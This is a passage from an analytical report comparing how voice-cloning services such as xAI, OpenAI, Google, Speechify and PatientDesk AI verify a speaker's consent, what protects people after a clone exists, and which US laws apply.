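Google added voice cloning to its Gemini speech models in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, reports that cloning requires a 30-second sample and a spoken consent recording from the voice's owner. Before creating the voice, Google's system checks that the same person speaks in both recordings.

According to Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, customers supply both reference audio and consent audio, whether they clone a voice in AI Studio, Google's website for developers, or by sending requests from a program. From these recordings, Google can either create a voice and store it or give the customer a temporary key to the voice that works for seven days.

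Neither Constantin nor Google's general speech guide gives the wording of the consent recording, so it is unclear whether the wording is fixed, as OpenAI's is. It is also unclear whether the speaker has to record live.

OpenAI and Google also let customers make a voice without a recording, by describing it in words, such as a calm adult with an American accent. Neither company asks for a consent recording in this case, because there is no speaker to compare it with. OpenAI tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character. Someone could still describe a well-known voice without naming its owner, but the result would probably be much less accurate than a clone, because a phrase like "smooth and rich" fits many people.

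### Speechify's change of procedure

Speechify has changed the most. It relied on self-attestation when Consumer Reports tested it in 2025. Developers who used its API had to supply the speaker's full name and email address as proof of consent, but anyone could type those in. The company stopped accepting these details from any customer on 23 September 2026, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*.

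In the new procedure, when the speaker is ready to record, the customer's program sends Speechify the speaker's name and gets back a phrase and an identifier. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the program sends the recording, the identifier and the voice sample together. Speechify transcribes the reading, compares it with the phrase it issued and checks that the same person is speaking in the reading and the sample. It keeps the reading as a record of consent.

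Each phrase works once, expires after a short time and belongs to one customer's workspace, so customers cannot reuse old consent recordings. Speechify's guide includes no example phrase, so it is unclear whether the words express consent. If they don't, the speaker may know less about what she is agreeing to than someone who reads OpenAI's sentence.

Speechify also returns separate errors when the speaker misreads the phrase, when the reading and the sample come from different speakers, and when the recording is unusable, for example because it is silent. A customer's program can respond differently to each. xAI's list of errors for the Enterprise route has no equivalent of the first two.

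Speechify normally gives developers 12 months' notice before it removes an old procedure. This time it gave much less, saying that cloning without checking whether the speaker agreed was "a safety liability". Another Speechify page, *Voice cloning consent*, describes consent as "enforced at the API, not left to policy". However, voices that customers had already made with a typed name and email address continue to work.

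These rules apply to Speechify's service for developers. Speechify accepted a recording with the wrong words from the Consumer Federation of America's testers, but they may have used a different product or an earlier version. Their result doesn't show that the new check fails, and Speechify's other products may not have one.

### Two levels of checking in Alania-2

PatientDesk AI's Turkish system, Alania-2, makes two kinds of voice clone, but the company checks only one of them. Saygili and colleagues are unusually frank about this difference.

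For a professional clone, the company further trains part of its speech model on one to five minutes of a person's speech. It requires its live reading and speaker comparison because the result is so close to the original voice. An instant clone needs only a short sample, preferably 20 to 30 seconds, and no further training. The user states that the speaker has consented, and the company stores that statement with the voice. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that nothing else prevents misuse of instant clones.

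Professional clones get a stricter check than instant clones, but their quality is not that much higher. In tests with four speakers, professional clones had an average similarity of 0.77 to real recordings of the person, compared with 0.65 for instant clones. Both averages are well above the company's threshold of 0.45.

If the check uses the same kind of speaker embedding as those quality tests, an average instant clone would pass the speaker comparison for a professional clone. Someone could then use an unchecked instant clone to help get past the professional clone's check, which is presumably why the company refuses to synthesise its current challenge sentences. It also plans to add live verification to instant clones, so people could no longer make them unchecked.

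PatientDesk AI is also the only company in this comparison with known error rates, but they are less reliable than they look because the test used only 13 speakers. Saygili and colleagues tested 2,460 pairs of recordings from different speakers and wrongly accepted 11 of them (0.45%). Thirteen speakers form only 78 possible pairs of people, so each pair of people appears about 30 times on average. All 11 errors could have come from two people who sound alike.

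The false rejection rate of 0.5% is harder to interpret. It cannot be a simple proportion of the 84 same-speaker pairs, because a single rejection would give a rate of 1.2%. The researchers may have estimated it from the spread of the scores, but they do not explain the calculation.

### The routes side by side

"Unclear" in the table means the company may have published the answer somewhere else. "None documented" means xAI's guide to creating a voice contains no such step.

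| Route | Who may clone | Phrase | Consent stated aloud | Speaker comparison | Live capture | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI console | Developers in the US, except Illinois | Appears to change | Not in published examples | Yes | Unclear, since a later page allows uploads | Not disclosed |
| xAI Enterprise API | Enterprise customers in the same area | None documented | None documented | None documented | No, takes a file | Not disclosed |
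| OpenAI, from a recording | Eligible customers | Fixed | Yes | Yes | No, takes files | None in its guide |
| Gemini voice replication | Users of AI Studio and the Gemini API | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Speechify API | API customers | New each time | Unclear | Yes | No, takes a file made after the phrase appears | None in its guide |
| Alania-2, professional clone | Customers | New each time | No, the user states it separately | Yes | Yes, in the browser | 0.5% false rejections, 0.45% false acceptances, 13 speakers |
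| Alania-2, instant clone | Customers | None | No, the user states it separately | No | No | No check to measure |

The table leaves out ElevenLabs, Microsoft, Resemble AI and Descript because their current procedures were not researched for this comparison. The 2025 tests of Resemble AI and Descript are too old to establish what those companies check now, as Speechify's case shows.

On paper, xAI's console compares reasonably well with the other products. It has a speaker comparison, and its phrase probably changes, unlike OpenAI's. Its main shortcoming is that it has no spoken consent statement.

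As far as the documentation shows, the Enterprise route is more like Alania-2's instant clones. But PatientDesk AI openly describes its instant clones as unverified, whereas xAI says that every voice goes through its check. If xAI does not yet check these uploads, it could do so using Speechify's procedure, which would add one request to obtain a phrase and two mandatory fields to the request that creates the voice.

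## What protects a person after a clone exists, or when it is made elsewhere

Even if xAI checked every uploaded file, it would do so only once, before creating the voice. Neither its announcement nor its documentation describes any technical limit on what the customer can make the voice say afterwards.

### An employee who leaves

The support agent who joined a competitor left a clone of her voice on her old employer's phone line. SpaceXSI's documentation describes custom voices as "scoped to your team". The employer's programs can make the voice speak any text, while any other customer who requests it gets a "not found" error. This keeps out her new employer and strangers who come across the voice's identifier, but it also keeps out the agent. If she opened her own account and requested her voice, she would get the same error as for a voice that never existed, so she couldn't tell whether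 the clone was still there.

The record that xAI returns for each voice has labels and a creation time, but no field for the speaker's name, the purpose she agreed to or an end date. The employer can change a label from "conversational" to "advertisement" at any time without her knowing, though the labels appear only to describe the voice and not to restrict its use. The documentation mentions no expiry date, so the clone presumably lasts until the employer deletes it or loses its account.

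A single request deletes the voice and the recording it was made from. Any program that then tries to use the voice gets an error, so the phone line could no longer generate new sentences in the agent's voice. But the employer would keep any audio it had already generated, such as a recorded greeting. It could also have downloaded the original recording before deleting the voice, and could use that file to make another clone, at xAI or elsewhere.

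### Whether the speaker can withdraw consent

xAI documents no way for the agent to delete the clone herself, because only her old employer's team can send the request. She can ask the employer to do it. She can also email xAI, which gives an address for reporting violations of its acceptable use policy, but an employer that uses the voice exactly as she once agreed may not have violated anything.

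xAI may also send her back to the employer. Under its business terms it only processes personal data on the customer's behalf, and outsiders have no rights under the contract. An outdated version of xAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) told people whose data a business had submitted to contact that business.

If she lives in California, she may have a legal right to deletion. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, list voice recordings among the data that the state's privacy law covers. xAI handles deletion requests under this law and reports on them in SpaceXSI's *CCPA Transparency Report*, but the process isn't designed specifically for cloned voices. She would probably have to send her request to the employer, because the employer decides what happens to the recording. The law also exempts many small businesses and allows companies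 to keep some data.

The employee's remaining protection is whatever agreement she signed. A careful release would list the permitted uses and require the employer to delete the clone when she leaves, but an employee may not be in a position to ask for one. The Hans India's *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Backlash Over Biometric Data Use* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found xAI had asked its staff for "perpetual, worldwide" rights to their faces and voices to help train chatbots. That project was separate from Custom Voices, but someone who signs a perpetual licence for a voice clone may be unable to withdraw consent later.

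xAI could give speakers more control without changing the check. It could ask for the speaker's email address during recording and send her a link that shows whether the clone still exists and lets her request its deletion. Employers would reasonably object if one click could silence their phone line overnight. A notice period, which both sides accept when she makes the recording, would deal with that.

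### What Senator Hassan asked

The agent at least knows that a clone of her voice exists. People who don't know their voices have been cloned depend on safeguards that don't require them to act. Senator Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee asked about many of these safeguards in her letters of 16 April 2026 to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed. She did not write to xAI, which launched Custom Voices two weeks later.

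Besides asking about live recording and the authenticity of verification audio, she asked ElevenLabs whether it monitors accounts and audio for scams, how many users it has banned, and how it stops them from coming back. She also asked how it protects public figures and children, whether it watermarks its audio, whether the public or the police can check if a clip came from its products, and whether customers have to explain why they want a clone.

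The counts of detected misuse that she asked for are hard to interpret on their own, because a company with a high count may have more misuse than its competitors or may just be better at detecting it. The share of detected cases that a company catches before the clone exists is more informative.

Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* quotes a general response from an ElevenLabs spokesperson, who described "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on cloning celebrities and both automated and human reviews. The other three companies did not immediately respond to Axios. A search in early December 2026 found no published replies to the letters, though the companies may have answered Hassan privately. Speechify began requiring a verified phrase from developers five months after Hassan's letter, but its explanation does not connect the change to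 the letter.

### Safeguards against later misuse

Identifying customers is the simplest of these safeguards. Consumer Reports found that most of the six companies it assessed did little to learn who their customers were. It wanted companies to identify customers and confirm the speaker's consent "at a bare minimum". Knowing who a customer is discourages people who fear being caught and gives investigators somewhere to start, but it doesn't prevent someone from cloning a voice that isn't theirs.

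A company can also scan the text that customers want spoken for phrases common in scams. According to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*, Consumer Reports recommended that companies flag and block such phrases automatically. This is difficult because scams are rare and resemble ordinary business. A bank's phone agent, for example, has good reason to ask a caller to confirm an account number.

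If 100 messages in a million were scams, a filter that caught 90% of them but also flagged 1% of honest messages would flag 90 scams and 9,999 honest messages. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. These figures are invented, but they show why a company would need to combine the filter with other signals, such as a new account suddenly making hundreds of calls, or have people review the flagged messages.

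To block clones of public figures' voices, a company stores speaker embeddings of people such as politicians and film stars and compares each new reference recording with them. This would usefully supplement xAI's check, because an impostor who fakes the passphrase with synthetic speech still has to supply a recording of the target, and that recording should match the stored embedding however good the fake is. But such a list would mostly leave out voice actors, influencers and the general public, who Sharma and colleagues argue may be at greater risk than celebrities because attackers prefer targets with less protection from platforms and the law.

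Watermarks can help trace audio after someone has released it. A watermark is a faint pattern that a speech generator adds to its output. Listeners can't hear it, but matching software can detect it. A pattern of 32 binary digits has more than four billion possible values, enough to identify the customer's account as well as the company. But compression, noise or a poor phone line can damage the pattern, and a clip without one may come from a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

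Investigators can sometimes recognise a company's output without a watermark. In *Testimony of Carl Szabo*, Szabo (2024) told a House committee that the security firm Pindrop compared the fake Biden robocall with samples from more than 120 speech generators and concluded with over 99% confidence that the audio came from ElevenLabs' technology. The analysis identified the company but not the customer. The public learned that a magician had made the audio when he told NBC News.

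Without a watermark, xAI could try to find the customer who made a suspicious clip by comparing it with every clone it stores, but so many comparisons would produce false matches, as they did with Kato's database of voice actors. Searching records of generated speech may not work either, because under xAI's terms, business customers may send personal data only through a mode that doesn't store generated speech.

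Gerstner is working on a way to tell whether the person speaking through a cloned voice is its rightful owner. It is meant for software that changes a speaker's voice as they talk, and it relies on the speaker's manner of speaking, which partly survives the change. She made more than 76,000 clips in which 46 people spoke through clones of their own and one another's voices. An ordinary speaker comparison network mostly grouped the clips by how they sounded, so she retrained it to recognise who was speaking. Her early results are promising, but the method wouldn't suit most uses of Custom Voices, where the words come from written text or an AI model and there is no human delivery to recognise.

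The table shows what xAI says about these safeguards in its announcement, Custom Voices guide, business terms and acceptable use policy.

| Safeguard | What xAI documents |
|---|---|
| Customer identification | Enterprise customers must contact the company and sign a contract; no identity check for console users |
| Monitoring for scams | A right to monitor use and block particular text or audio; no list of scam phrases |
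| Blocks on public figures' voices | None; a general ban on deceptive impersonation |
| Watermarks | A ban on removing watermarks or data about a file's origin; no statement that its speech contains either |
| Recognising its own speech | No tool mentioned |

xAI's ban on removing watermarks covers all its services, including images, so it isn't evidence that cloned speech has a watermark. OpenAI's *Service Terms* has a similar ban specifically for voices that customers create from a written description. Those customers must also disclose that the speech is AI-generated and require their own users to do the same. xAI forbids customers to pass off its output as human-made, which is weaker than requiring them to tell listeners that it is AI-generated.

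xAI had already received a request for more. Senator Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies, including xAI, on 16 March 2026, ahead of the midterm elections. As Sen. Mark Warner's office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) sets out, he asked AI companies to label the media they generate and require resellers to do the same. He also wanted them to share detection methods with platforms and news organisations, give victims of impersonation a way to report it, and look for impersonation campaigns themselves. When xAI announced Custom Voices six weeks later, the only safeguard it described was the check before creation.

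### What the law covers

The agent's legal position depends heavily on where she lives, because the United States has no general federal right over one's own voice.

In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints. Before collecting one, a company has to tell the person in writing why it wants the voiceprint and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks these rules negligently, or $5,000 if it does so intentionally or recklessly.

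This is probably why xAI does not offer Custom Voices in Illinois, although the company gives no reason. To compare speakers, xAI has to make speaker embeddings, which a court might well treat as voiceprints, so the safety check could create legal risk even when it works perfectly. Texas also regulates voiceprints, but only its attorney general can sue, and xAI does offer the feature there. This suggests that the company is mainly worried about lawsuits from individuals. Its sister service X has already faced one in Cook County, Illinois, which according to VPNOverview accused X of processing and storing residents' biometric data without explicit consent.

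The Illinois act also comes close to making consent expire, because a company must destroy a voiceprint once it has served its original purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. But employers may make signing the release a condition of employment, so even this law would not guarantee the agent a free choice. If xAI applies the exclusion based on the customer's location, a customer in Ohio could still submit the voice of a person in Chicago.

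Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers how people use a voice. The advocacy group Public Citizen describes it as protection "against strangers cloning one's voice and profiting off it". A narrator in Nashville could use it against a company that sold audiobooks in an unauthorised clone of her voice. The support agent would have a harder case, because her former employer is not a stranger and can point to the consent she gave.

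The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a national right over one's voice and appearance. According to S&P Global (2026), people and companies would be liable for distributing unauthorised AI replicas of either, and platforms would be liable for hosting replicas they knew the person had not consented to. RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026) says every American would have this right, with exceptions for uses such as news reporting and satire. The bill's supporters include OpenAI, Google, IBM and the RIAA, which represents record companies.

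The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June 2026 (Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). Blackburn tried to pass it in the full Senate on 30 September, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), so it was still not law at the start of October.

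Federal rules mostly address particular kinds of deception. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to get money can face ordinary fraud charges. Since February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission has treated AI voices in robocalls as artificial voices, which callers generally may not use without the recipient's prior consent. A Federal Trade Commission rule prohibits impersonating businesses and government agencies, but when it took effect in April 2024, it did not cover impersonating a private person, such as someone's son.

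The AI Fraud Accountability Act, a bill from March 2026, would fill part of that gap. Biometric Update reports that it would make it a crime to use a digital impersonation with intent to defraud, punishable by up to three years in prison, and would apply to offenders abroad. It would also set up a working group on detecting and tracing such impersonations.

Most of these laws target the person who misuses a voice and are less clear about the company whose service made the clone. The Consumer Federation of America argues in its draft complaint against Speechify that existing consumer law covers such companies, and that letting people open accounts without verifying their identity is an unfair practice. If regulators or courts accepted that argument, it could apply to other cloning services.

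Even a law that clearly applies may not lead to a conviction. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the Biden robocall $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

### Does one company's check matter when cloning is everywhere?

xAI's safeguards cannot stop someone from cloning a voice with another tool. Social Media Today pointed out at launch that AI tools would produce more deepfakes with or without Custom Voices.

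Open models strengthen this argument much more than lax competitors do. Sharma and colleagues list Coqui TTS and Tortoise-TTS among the free tools that people run on their own computers. A clone needs about three seconds of audio, according to the software company McAfee, which Axios cites. Lawmakers could require every commercial service to adopt a check, but someone who has downloaded a model can remove any check that came with it. Running the model doesn't require an account either, so no company has a record of what that person made.

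The time it takes to set up an open model is a bigger obstacle for casual users than for fraud rings, because a fraud ring can spread that time over many voices. If setup takes ten hours, a prankster who wants one voice spends all ten hours on it, while a fraud ring that clones 500 voices spends 72 seconds of setup time per voice.

The rewards also differ. Hassan's letters describe a man who went to prison for his part in a scam that took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families, who said the callers had imitated their relatives' voices. That averages nearly $7,000 per family, so even if only one call in 50 worked, each call would be worth more than $130. At that return, the extra 72 seconds would hardly matter to a gang.

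Much harmful cloning is on a smaller scale, though. Sharma and colleagues mention a high-school athletic director who used a clone to attribute racist statements to the school's principal. Someone like him needs only one voice, so he can't spread the effort of learning a new tool over many clones. He might still learn one if he is angry enough, but he would have more time to reconsider.

The Biden robocall also shows that people don't always choose the tool that is hardest to trace. Open cloning models already existed in January 2024, but the magician used a commercial service. Commercial services are convenient, often sound better, and need no special hardware.

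An impostor whom xAI turns away may switch to an open model and leave no trace, whereas one who succeeds at xAI leaves an account, perhaps payment details, and a stored recording. Allowing the clone could therefore make the impostor easier to catch, but only if the company could link a harmful clip to an account, and it would use the person whose voice was cloned as bait. A better approach is to refuse the clone and keep a record of the failed attempt, so that repeated failures against different people's voices stand out. xAI does not disclose whether it does this.

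With a common standard, fewer people refused by one commercial service could clone the voice at another. OpenAI, Google and Speechify's service for developers already compare speakers, as xAI's console does. Each additional company that does so leaves fewer alternatives, so the companies that check lose fewer customers to less careful competitors. Open models would remain outside the standard, but people who wanted to avoid it would increasingly have to install and run the software themselves.
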